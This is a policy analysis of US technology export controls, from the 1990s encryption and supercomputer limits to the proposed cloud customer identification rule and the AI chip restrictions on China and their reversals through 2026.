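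Participants disagreed about whether the controls had achieved anything. In 1996 the Bureau called them "essential" to slowing the spread of powerful encryption abroad, and a State Department official told the court in Bernstein's case that wider use of encryption would help foreign targets hide information. Critics thought the controls mostly did harm. New America describes a campaign against policies that threatened innovation and human rights, and *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) reports that industry regarded the January rules as a victory. A later version, *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th and the 21st Centuries* (Diffie and Landau, 2007), treats the failings of the encryption controls as typical of export law.

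Key recovery clearly failed, and the Bureau of Industry and Security later deleted the license exception for it as obsolete. It is harder to say whether the controls delayed the spread of strong encryption. If they discouraged companies from building it into their products, as critics complained, they did slow its spread, which is what the intelligence agencies wanted. Outsiders can't tell how much useful intelligence any delay produced, because the relevant records are secret.

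### Computers and country tiers

Fast computers help engineers design nuclear weapons, submarines and aircraft, and the United States had long restricted their export. It rated them in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) recount in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* that the Department of Commerce required a license in 1992 for any computer above 195 MTOPS and raised the threshold to 1,500 in 1994. The United States had wanted 2,000 under its supercomputer agreement with Japan, the other main producer, but Japan protested that the United States had acted alone and would go only to 1,500.

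From January 1996 the limit depended on the buyer's country. Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no license. Tier 2, which included Latin America and much of Southeast Asia, needed one above 10,000 MTOPS. In tier 3, which included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, the limit was 7,000 for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. The rules essentially banned exports to tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea. (The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 also sorted countries into tiers.)

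The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tracked these limits in a series of reports. GAO's *Export Controls* noted that exporters now had to determine themselves whether a buyer was civilian or military, which was especially hard in China. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons center, and a Chinese military institute got a Sun Microsystems computer through a Hong Kong distributor. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) records that an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export law and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

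Congress responded with a law that made exporters notify Commerce before shipping a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3. Any of several departments could then force a license application by objecting within ten days. The law also required the President to justify each increase in the limits. There were five more between 1999 and 2002:

| Announced | Tier 2 limit (MTOPS) | Tier 3 limit, civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
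|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | None (merged with tier 1) | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | None | 190,000 |

The limit for military buyers in tier 3 countries rose to 6,500 MTOPS in the 1999 round, and in August 2000 the government ended the distinction between military and civilian buyers. The threshold for advance notices changed separately, after a waiting period set by Congress. It reached 28,000 MTOPS in February 2001. By then the President had announced a licensing threshold of 85,000 MTOPS, and the notice threshold rose to the same level on March 20.

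Officials raised the limits quickly because ordinary computers were getting faster. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor performed between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, so a single chip already exceeded the 1996 military limit. Manufacturers expected to sell an eight-processor server with 26,000 MTOPS by early 2001, and officials set the new limit just above that, at 28,000. By 2004 most new desktop computers performed between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Many of them would have needed a license for export to a civilian buyer in China under the 1996 limit. Even a desktop with 6,000 MTOPS was about 30 times as fast as the machines that Commerce had treated as high-performance computers in 1992.

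### Whether the increases were justified

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective because it covered individual machines. Engineers had linked uncontrolled computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. One such cluster was at a research center in India, a tier 3 country. MTOPS was also a poor measure, since it depended heavily on clock speed and left out factors such as the time needed to fetch data from memory. GAO also found that the President's August 2000 report to Congress addressed only 22 of 172 known military uses of computers at or below the new limit.

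Two years later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examined the justification for raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS. The President's report had predicted that servers of about that speed, with 32 Intel Itanium processors, would be widely available in early 2002, and named ten companies as producers. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making one. Officials had relied on what the industry told them. There was also little sign that the old limit was reducing sales. In 2001 Commerce received 16 license applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15, six of them for China. Computers at or below the new limit could meet 98 percent of the US military's computing needs.

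The Department of Commerce replied that it had reviewed the matter thoroughly. The State Department agreed that the justification had gaps but argued that clusters had made the computers impossible to control. GAO responded by citing an October 2001 Defense Department analysis, which found that a cluster was not equivalent to a single powerful machine. Experts had also told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one.

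GAO's basic objection was that nobody had worked out what a limit at any given level would prevent. This objection underlies what may seem to be two conflicting complaints, that the limits were too low to matter and that the government raised them too fast. Defense officials told GAO that they had based the 190,000 figure on the market and on what the administration believed it could control. Exporters can fairly easily predict a limit chosen that way from the industry's product plans, but it is a poor guide to where the military danger begins.

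When the United States raised its limit to 190,000 MTOPS on its own, the other Wassenaar members still had a limit of 28,000, so a French or Japanese manufacturer could need a license for a computer that an American rival could export without one. Wassenaar members agreed to the higher figure in December 2002, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) reports that the United States adopted the change a year later.

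The unit used to measure computer performance, MTOPS, changed far more slowly than the limits. A Stanford study commissioned by the government called MTOPS a poor basis for control in 1995, but Congress wrote the unit into law, and Commerce told GAO in 2002 that it couldn't replace MTOPS without new legislation. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced it with weighted teraflops, which count trillions of calculations per second. GAO (2006) found that the President's justification for the change did not fully meet the legal requirements.

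### What carries over to AI

Both cases show how quickly a fixed numerical limit can become outdated. Clusters also raised the problem that the 2023 density test addresses for AI chips. But the computer limits of the 1990s only rose, so a company that invested under the 1996 limits did not lose access when they changed, although a buyer who wanted a machine just above the limit had a reason to wait for the next increase. The chip controls since 2022 have been both tightened and loosened, which is much worse for investors.

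Governments need to check claims about foreign availability before dismissing or accepting them. The President excluded foreign availability from consideration for encryption, although foreign products could defeat the purpose of the control. For computers, the government accepted the industry's forecasts too readily. GAO's *Export Controls* had already found in 1998 that US manufacturers reported losing no sales in tier 3 countries to foreign competitors.

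Model weights are as easy to copy as an encryption program, but much harder to recreate. The methods behind strong encryption were in published papers, and a competent programmer in almost any country could turn them into working software. Reproducing a leading closed-weight model from a paper takes a huge number of AI chips and a great deal of money. Few companies hold such weights, so officials can identify them all, and each company has commercial reasons to protect its weights. A control on weights could therefore remain effective for longer than the key-length limits did, provided that nobody steals or publishes the weights and no foreign developer trains an equally good model. To check for such a model, the government would need regular assessments of what is available abroad. In 2002, senior Commerce officials told GAO that they did not have the resources to complete such assessments.

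## The proposed customer identification rule for cloud providers, 2021 onwards

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told cloud providers in advisory opinions that they did not need to ask about a customer's nationality. The first serious attempt to make them ask began as a measure against hackers, and the government extended it to AI almost three years later. BIS published a proposed rule in January 2024 and collected comments. No final rule appears to have followed, so no provider has to comply.

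### Two executive orders and an unfinished rule

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, the White House's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), on January 19, 2021, his last full day in that term. The order did not mention AI. It covered infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the rental of computing power, storage and networks over the internet. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving to new ones before investigators could get the records. Resellers abroad made the hackers harder to trace. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to propose rules that would make American providers verify their foreign customers and let the Secretary block accounts from particular countries or persons.

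The department missed the deadline for proposing a rule by two and a half years. In September 2021 it published an advance notice, the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), which drew 21 comments. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI. Under it, cloud providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, and to make their foreign resellers verify customers' identities. BIS covered both orders in its proposed rule, the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on January 29, 2024.

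Companies got plenty of notice by the standards of export controls. They had three months to comment, and BIS expected to give them up to a year to comply with a final rule. But they couldn't tell whether a final rule would ever come. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump issued in 2021, requires the Commerce Department only to propose rules, which it has done, and sets no deadline for finishing them. On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 but left the 2021 order in place. ETO AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as not yet enacted, based on text collected that March.

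The repeal of the 2023 order removed the basis for the proposed duties concerning foreign resellers and AI training. Identity checks by American providers, record-keeping, exemptions and the power to block accounts all come from the 2021 order. The department might be able to keep the reseller duties, since the 2021 order names foreign resellers as part of the problem and calls for standards to verify any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee". Reports on AI training would be harder to justify under an order about hacking.

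### Whom providers would have to identify

The proposal defined IaaS as a service that provides computing resources on which customers can run software they choose. This included free trials, virtual machines that share one computer, and whole machines rented to a single customer. BIS also wanted to cover content delivery networks (which keep copies of web pages close to readers), proxy services, and domain name lookup. These services are hard to reconcile with the definition, because their customers don't normally install software on them. The trade association i2Coalition (2024) complained that key terms lacked coherent definitions.

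The duties would apply to American companies and their foreign branches. BIS excluded foreign subsidiaries after commenters argued that covering them would go beyond the 2021 order. An American cloud company could therefore serve foreign customers through a subsidiary incorporated in Singapore without following the rule, although a subsidiary that resold its parent's service might count as a foreign reseller.

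Each provider would need a written customer identification program. It would first have to find out whether a customer and its owners were American, using "reasonable due diligence", and if they all were, the rule would not apply to the account. From a foreign customer, it would collect:

- name and address, and the places where the customer would use the service
- the source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet
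- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses used to reach the account, with the time of each access

The 2021 order had also listed national identification numbers, but BIS left them out because it considered them unduly burdensome. The provider would then check the details against documents or other evidence until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. Each provider could choose its own methods and allow restricted use of an account while it checked.

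If the customer was a company, the provider would have to identify its beneficial owners in the same way. BIS defined these as individuals who exercise substantial control over the customer or own at least 25 percent of it. In a company with five equal shareholders, each owns only 20 percent, so the provider would have to find out who controls it. BIS asked the public what "substantial control" should mean.

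### Resellers, records and power to block accounts

A provider could sell through a foreign reseller only if the reseller had an identification program that met the same standard. If the provider learned that a reseller was failing to run one, it would have to take steps to close the account, and it would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew the reseller had not fixed the problem. Providers would keep customer records for two years after an account was closed or last used.

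Each provider would certify its program to the department once a year. It would describe its methods, list its foreign resellers, and report the number of foreign customers it had failed to verify and the date it would cut each one off. The department would not routinely receive the names of verified customers. Willful violations could bring a $1 million fine or, for an individual, 20 years in prison.

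Providers could avoid the identity checks only by asking the Secretary for an exemption. To qualify, a provider would have to set up an "abuse deterrence program", which meant watching for signs of malicious activity and responding to them. The Secretary would consider whether the provider cooperated with investigators and shared data with other providers. The Secretary would have no deadline for deciding and could revoke an exemption at any time.

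The exemption did not cover reports on AI training. Once a provider had "knowledge" (as defined in the Export Administration Regulations, or EAR) of a deal that could result in a foreign person training a covered model, it would have 15 days to report it. The report would name the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the dates of the training run, the type of chip and the customer's precautions against theft of the weights. BIS could ask for more information, but the customer would not need permission to go ahead.

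The Secretary could stop a customer only through "special measures", which could ban or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person, or for everyone in a country where many people used American cloud services for cyberattacks. The Secretary would have to consult other departments, publish reasons and renew the measure after a year. Most companies get less explanation when BIS adds them to an export control list. The proposal is inconsistent about timing. According to the preamble, a measure would take effect 30 days after publication, but under the rule itself the Secretary would impose it immediately and providers would have at least 180 days to act.

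### A scheme for the largest customers

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed thorough checks on a few customers instead of basic checks on all foreign ones. Their proposal focused on AI from the start and addressed the gap that let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy. They opposed a blanket ban on such rentals, arguing that a provider can see how much computing a customer uses and cut off access, whereas an exported chip cannot be recalled.

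Their checks would begin at a threshold measured in total operations. They suggested setting it at the amount used to train the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they could estimate a customer's total operations without looking at its data or code. Providers would get warnings when a customer reached 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and would cut off anyone who reached it without passing the checks.

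| | Department of Commerce proposal | Egan and Heim |
|---|---|---|
| Who is checked | All foreign customers | Customers above a compute threshold, including American ones |
| Details collected | Identity, payment, contact details, internet addresses, beneficial owners | Company records, directors, owners' nationality and ID numbers, purpose of the computing |
| Reports to the government | Foreign training of certain large models | Customers that match a high-risk profile |
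| Grounds for refusal | Failed identity check or a special measure | Failed check or, if BIS amended the EAR, being on the Entity List |

The high-risk profile could include unclear funding, directors affiliated with research institutions in a country of concern, or large flows of data to such a country. Egan and Heim also saw that the two approaches could be combined, with light checks for every IaaS customer under the 2021 order and thorough checks for customers above the threshold.

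Such a threshold needs regular revision, as the computer limits of the 1990s did. Egan and Heim expected the computing used for training to keep doubling every six to twelve months. At that pace it would grow 8 to 64 times in three years, and a threshold fixed in 2023 would soon cover many ordinary customers. More efficient training methods, however, are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers get the same capability from less computing.

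### One purchase under both designs

Suppose a Chinese AI developer sets up a shell company in a country allied with the United States, with a local lawyer as its only director and shareholder. The shell goes to a reseller there, which has accounts with two American cloud providers. Through the reseller it rents 1.7 million hours on H100 chips from each provider, equivalent to about 2,400 chips for a month. At the chip's peak speed of 989.5 trillion operations per second, each half of the purchase comes to

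1.7 million × 3,600 seconds × 989.5 trillion ≈ 6.1 × 10^24 operations.

If the threshold is 10^25 operations, each half is at 61 percent of it and the whole purchase is at 121 percent.

Under the 2024 proposal, every foreign account needs an identity check, so the shell could not avoid one by splitting the purchase. The reseller would ask for the shell's details and its beneficial owners. The lawyer's passport and the company registration are genuine, so they would pass. The reseller might discover the developer if it asked who was paying or noticed logins from China, but it earns money from the sale and has little reason to investigate closely. The two American providers would be responsible for the reseller's customer identification program but would not have to check the shell themselves.

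If the reseller knew that the shell was training a covered model, it would report this to both providers, which would pass the reports to the department. Officials could then add the two halves together. If the shell used a different reseller for each half, neither might know enough to file a report. Even a complete report would not stop the training unless the Secretary had already imposed a special measure. If the department finalized only the provisions that the 2021 order clearly authorizes, the providers would identify the reseller but might never learn of the shell.

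Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the result depends on who the provider counts as its customer. If it counts the shell separately, both providers get a warning at 50 percent and neither gets one at 80. If it counts the reseller, this purchase and the reseller's other business could together pass the threshold. The provider would then have to investigate who was subletting the chips, and would examine the shell's funding and purpose much more closely than the 2024 proposal required.

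Egan and Heim anticipated split purchases and suggested that providers share information to detect them. Competition law might restrict this sharing, so they wanted the government to publish guidance. They also mentioned private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. This would catch a shell company that gave both providers the same name, but a developer can easily set up two shell companies and use a different one with each provider.

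A stronger obstacle is that training works best on one large cluster with fast connections, so splitting a single run between providers would slow it down badly. But Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much computing as the final run, because of the experiments involved. The developer in the example could run its experiments with one provider and the final run with the other, with very little loss of speed.

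The best chance of catching the shell company may come before any formal check. A customer can't usually order thousands of advanced chips with a credit card, and Egan and Heim expect purchases of this size to go through a sales team. A salesperson should question why an unknown company with one director needs 2,400 H100s.

### What bank checks catch and miss

Both designs borrow from banking, where "know your customer" (KYC) rules have existed for decades. From 1972, American banks had to report large cash transactions, but regulators did not enforce the requirement and few banks complied. According to Egan and Heim, a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion. Like the shell that split its purchase, customers broke up their deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit. Congress eventually made splitting deposits this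 way, known as structuring, a crime.

This history is good evidence that KYC duties achieve little without penalties. It is weaker evidence that they work with penalties, because a rise in reports shows that banks complied but not how much crime they prevented.

Shell companies have long been a problem for the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the Treasury that enforces the bank rules. Egan and Heim hoped that a new requirement for companies to disclose their owners, due to start in January 2024, would help. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Even before that, the requirement would not have covered the shell company in the example, because it applied only to companies formed or registered to do business in the United States.

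Banks' identity checks are also expensive. Financial institutions in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on complying with financial crime rules in 2022. Banks also have international help that cloud providers lack, including common standards and a network of 166 national financial intelligence units. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that this difference makes the comparison with banks invalid, because foreign cloud providers generally do not verify identities. Egan and Heim accept that a scheme needs international support to last, and propose a similar international body for computing. They would start with an American scheme and then build international support for it.

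Identity checks can catch people who use their own names, and they make it harder to use someone else's. They also leave payment and access records, which can help investigators even when the check fails. These records are more useful against money laundering than against the theft or training of a model, because a court can freeze a bank account but cannot recall copies of model weights.

### Objections in the public comments

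BIS answered the 2021 comments in its proposal. It has not officially answered the 2024 comments, which it would normally do in a final rule.

Many critics doubted that the checks would stop hackers. Voci pointed out that malicious actors lie about who they are, and that in 2023 they took an average of 62 minutes to move from the first machine they compromised to others on the network. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) gave the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that used valid accounts and went undetected for a long time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* warned that hackers would escape the extra scrutiny by recruiting Americans to open accounts for them or by inventing American identities.

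These are good objections to the rule as a defense against hackers, who may need only a cheap server for a few hours. They are less convincing for AI training, which takes thousands of chips for weeks and gives a provider time to investigate. The Chamber sensibly asked the department to write separate rules for the two problems. The Chamber and the Institute for Security and Technology both preferred abuse deterrence programs to identity checks, but such programs are designed to detect signs of an attack, and a company training a model may show none. If the department finalized the exemption without the training reports, an exempt provider would not have to identify or report foreign AI developers.

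The department estimated that the rule would cost between about $271,000 and $171.7 million a year. The low figure assumes that the whole industry opens only 2,000 accounts a year that need checking, which is hard to believe. The high figure includes 1,812 telecommunications resellers, most of which probably don't sell cloud services. Neither figure includes what foreign resellers would spend on their own programs, and the department could not put a value on the benefits. Voci expected small providers to suffer most, since they would need new compliance staff. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the cost would fall mainly on a few large companies.

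Privacy was a particular concern in Europe, where regulators already suspected that American agencies could access data held by American cloud providers. Voci feared that a new duty to collect names and internet addresses would add to that suspicion and endanger agreements on transatlantic data flows. The department had told earlier commenters that the information was either unprotected or covered by exemptions in privacy law, but it did not say which exemptions.

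Voci also expected foreign customers to move to providers that asked fewer questions, including Chinese ones. Egan and Heim saw the same danger in acting alone, although a high threshold would spare most customers the checks. The Chamber proposed checking only customers from countries of concern, or at least exempting those from allied and friendly countries. Allies would welcome that, but it would also exempt the shell company in the example. The government could instead exempt small accounts in allied countries and check very large purchases wherever the customer is based.

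The proposed rule's definition of a dangerous AI model was vague. It covered models with "technical parameters of concern" that could help with any of a long list of activities, from finding software vulnerabilities to spreading disinformation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that it could capture all sufficiently large models. Executive Order 14110 had a stopgap threshold of 10^26 operations, but the proposed definition had no such figure. The department said the Secretary would publish exact technical conditions later and update them as the technology changed. It planned to use interpretive rules, which agencies can normally issue without asking for comments, so a provider's duty to report could have changed without warning.

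## Chip controls on China and their reversals, 2022 to 2026

The United States has controlled AI chip exports to China since 2022, long enough for companies and governments to adapt. At first the weakness was that companies could design around the published limits, as Nvidia did twice with chips that fell just within them. From April 2025 the larger problem was unstable policy. The US government restricted one of those chips that month, and eight months later President Trump agreed to allow sales to China of a different chip with almost seven times its computing performance.

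### Slower links: the A800 and H800

The controls began on August 26, 2022, when the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license, effective immediately, to send its A100 and H100 chips to China. BIS published a general rule on October 7. It covered chips that had both a processing performance of at least 4,800, calculated much as total processing performance (TPP) is now, and the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

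The second test made sense because training a large model depends on fast connections between chips. But a chip needed a license only if it met both tests, so Nvidia avoided the requirement by keeping the processors and slowing the connections.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 |
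| H100 | 15,832 | 19 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19 | 900 | 4,800 |

The A800 was on the market within weeks of the rule, and the H800 followed in 2023. The H800 had less than half the H100's link speed, but engineers can partly make up for slower links by scheduling calculations to run while data is in transit. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

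### Fewer calculations, faster memory: the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link test in October 2023 and replaced it with total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. The new rules were meant to "reinforce" the 2022 controls on chips useful to China's military, according to *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*, in which BIS announced further revisions the following spring. The A800 and H800 now fell into the strictest category, which starts at a TPP of 4,800. A second category covered weaker data center chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2.

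Companies expected to have until November 17 to comply, but on October 23 the government told Nvidia that the requirement already applied to its most powerful data center chips.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, 1.3 percent below the lower limit. Its density of 2.9 was also just low enough. Nvidia could keep the density down by using a large piece of silicon and disabling much of its computing capacity.

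The H20 would be a poor choice for training a large model but is much better at running one, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each new piece of text. A model with 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read all of them about 57 times a second (4,000 gigabytes per second ÷ 70 gigabytes) and the H100 about 48 times, so the H20 could be faster for a single user. With many users at once, each reading of the weights serves all of them, and the H100's greater computing performance matters more.

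In December 2024, BIS restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside AI processors. The restriction covered memory with bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, and the law firm Cleary notes that, according to BIS, every stack then in production exceeded that limit. Chinese chipmakers could no longer buy the memory by itself, but the control did not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, so Chinese cloud companies could still buy 96 gigabytes of it in each H20.

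In December 2023, then Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip designers that if they redesigned a chip around a threshold to enable AI work, "I'm going to control it the very next day." But the H20 remained legal to sell for another sixteen months. The warning made the rule less certain without stopping the sales, which is a bad result for a government that wants either deterrence or predictability.

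### The H20 is restricted, then allowed for a price

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. A few days later, it told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely. The requirement also covered other chips with the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. The published test for AI chips at the time used neither of these, so nobody could have found the new limit by reading the regulations. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it no longer expected to use.

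Three months later, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licenses. In August, President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed sales. Nvidia told investors that month that the government had issued no regulation to put the payment into effect, so exporters had no published terms for it. The statute that governs the licenses forbids fees in connection with license applications.

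Chinese regulators responded by summoning Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including hidden remote access. Nvidia denied that the chip allowed such access. The regulators also discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

Trump met President Xi Jinping in autumn 2025, and on December 8 he announced that Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States.

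### What the January 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the terms five weeks later. This final rule took effect when it was published on January 15. Exporters still need a license, but the bureau now reviews applications for China and Macau case by case, instead of with a presumption of denial, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the exporter makes a long list of certifications.

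BIS evidently set the limits to fit existing products. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900. According to the rule's summary, the chip also had to be on sale in the United States already, so a company could not design a new chip for China that fell just within the limits.

Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the amount shipped for use in the United States. If American customers have received a million H200s, Nvidia can export up to 500,000. The US count runs from the chip's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the license application, so the allowance does not shrink when American buyers switch to a newer chip. Only the exporter and the government are likely to know the US figure for a given chip, so a Chinese customer cannot work out how much of the allowance remains.

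The introduction to the rule describes the cap in terms of shipments, but the binding text measures it in total TPP. The two measures give the same limit for a single chip model, but they would differ if BIS let an exporter pool two models. American sales of 100,000 chips with a TPP of 20,000 would then permit exports of 50,000 chips with a TPP of 10,000 if the cap were measured in shipments, but 100,000 if it were measured in total TPP.

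The exporter must also show that sales to China won't delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for them. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips match the application. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's qualification "at any time and for any reason", and the laboratory's clients then lose case-by-case review until they find another.

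Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to be shipped there before they go to China. This route also lets the government collect its 25 percent, which AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes as a tariff on chips imported into the United States before shipment to China.

### Checks by the Chinese buyer

The rule requires Chinese buyers to have know-your-customer procedures that keep military users, weapons programs and companies on the Entity List from using the chips remotely. The United States has never finalized such a requirement for its own cloud companies. The exporter obtains a description of the buyer's procedures and of the site's physical security, and gives both to BIS.

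The exporter must also list any intended cloud customers located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or with a parent company headquartered there. This makes sense for a data center with a few large tenants. But nearly every customer of a cloud provider like Alibaba is Chinese, so the list, if the rule is read literally, could include every business that plans to rent an H200. The rule does not specify how to handle customers who sign up after the application.

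A buyer that rents out computing power must also promise not to transfer model weights trained on the chips to any user that the license application did not disclose, unless BIS authorizes it. Several Chinese companies, including Alibaba, publish their model weights for anyone to download. The rule has no exception for publication, and BIS could read the promise as forbidding it.

BIS reserves the right to verify the certifications by any method it considers appropriate. But an inspection inside a Chinese data center needs the Chinese government's cooperation, and the exporter gets most of its information from its customer. The checks on who uses the chips are therefore much weaker than the laboratory tests, which American companies carry out in the United States.

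### Slow licenses, fast licenses

When licenses are reviewed case by case, the speed and consistency of licensing matter as much as the text of the rules. In August 2025, Reuters reported that turmoil at the top of BIS had stalled thousands of license applications for exports to China and the rest of the world. One official called it the longest backlog in more than thirty years. A buyer in an allied country could face a long delay even though no rule about its country had changed.

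By contrast, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pushed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. If both reports are right, an applicant's wait depended partly on what senior officials wanted at the time.

Outsiders can rarely test this, because license decisions are confidential. But in November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released data on AI chips for China. BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips from December 2025 through May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had requested. It cleared Tencent for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000.

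All four are on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31 percent of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official quoted in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), doubted that the Commerce Department had conducted any serious security review. The department replied that the January rule imposes significant extra security requirements. The approvals do not by themselves show a breach of that rule, which uses the export regulations' definition of a military end user and does not mention the Pentagon's list. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that the Pentagon added some buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared their licenses. Exporters were still getting different signals from two departments about the same customer.

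### Beijing restricts the chips that Washington allows

By May 2026 Washington had cleared about ten companies to buy Nvidia's H200, but no chips had been delivered. Kessler told Congress in July that a "very small quantity" had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

The main obstacle by then was Beijing, which was restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. In August it began to admit some H200s under its own import licenses, also granted case by case. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries. The United States was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

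The two governments' conditions left very few places to put the chips. Washington kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centers outside China and Macau, while Beijing wanted most of the chips kept off the mainland. Hong Kong satisfied both, since US export rules treat it as part of China, but it lacked the electricity to run them, as Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* points out. (Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad, until the November 2026 rule restricted that too.)

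By early November, around 600,000 H200s were reportedly in storage in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping the chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, but the 600,000 chips reported in Hong Kong would cost $12 billion even at $20,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as sales or one of the figures is wrong.

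### The 50 percent ownership rule

BIS used to treat a subsidiary of a company on the Entity List as a separate company, so an exporter could often sell to the subsidiary without a license. On September 29, 2025, BIS closed this loophole with an interim final rule that took effect immediately. The rule extended the restrictions to any company owned 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed parties. It adds listed parties' stakes together, so a chip designer owned 30 percent by one listed company and 25 percent by another is covered.

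The threshold is clear and easy to apply when a customer's ownership is known, but a listed owner could get below it by selling a few shares. BIS anticipated this by treating a significant minority stake as a red flag requiring further checks. An exporter who knew that a customer had a listed owner but not how large the stake was had to find out or apply for a license. The rule is very hard to apply to a private Chinese company that doesn't publish its ownership.

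On October 9, China announced sweeping new controls on rare earths, minerals essential for magnets and electronics. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. At the end of the month, he and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, under which each side suspended its new controls for a year. These included the US ownership rule, which had been in force for six weeks.

The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on September 23 that the truce would run for two more months, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), so companies had almost seven weeks of political notice. Legal notice came only four days before the deadline, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) became available for public inspection on November 5. It appeared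 in the Federal Register on November 9. The bureau said it had not considered the public comments on the original rule, by then more than a year old.

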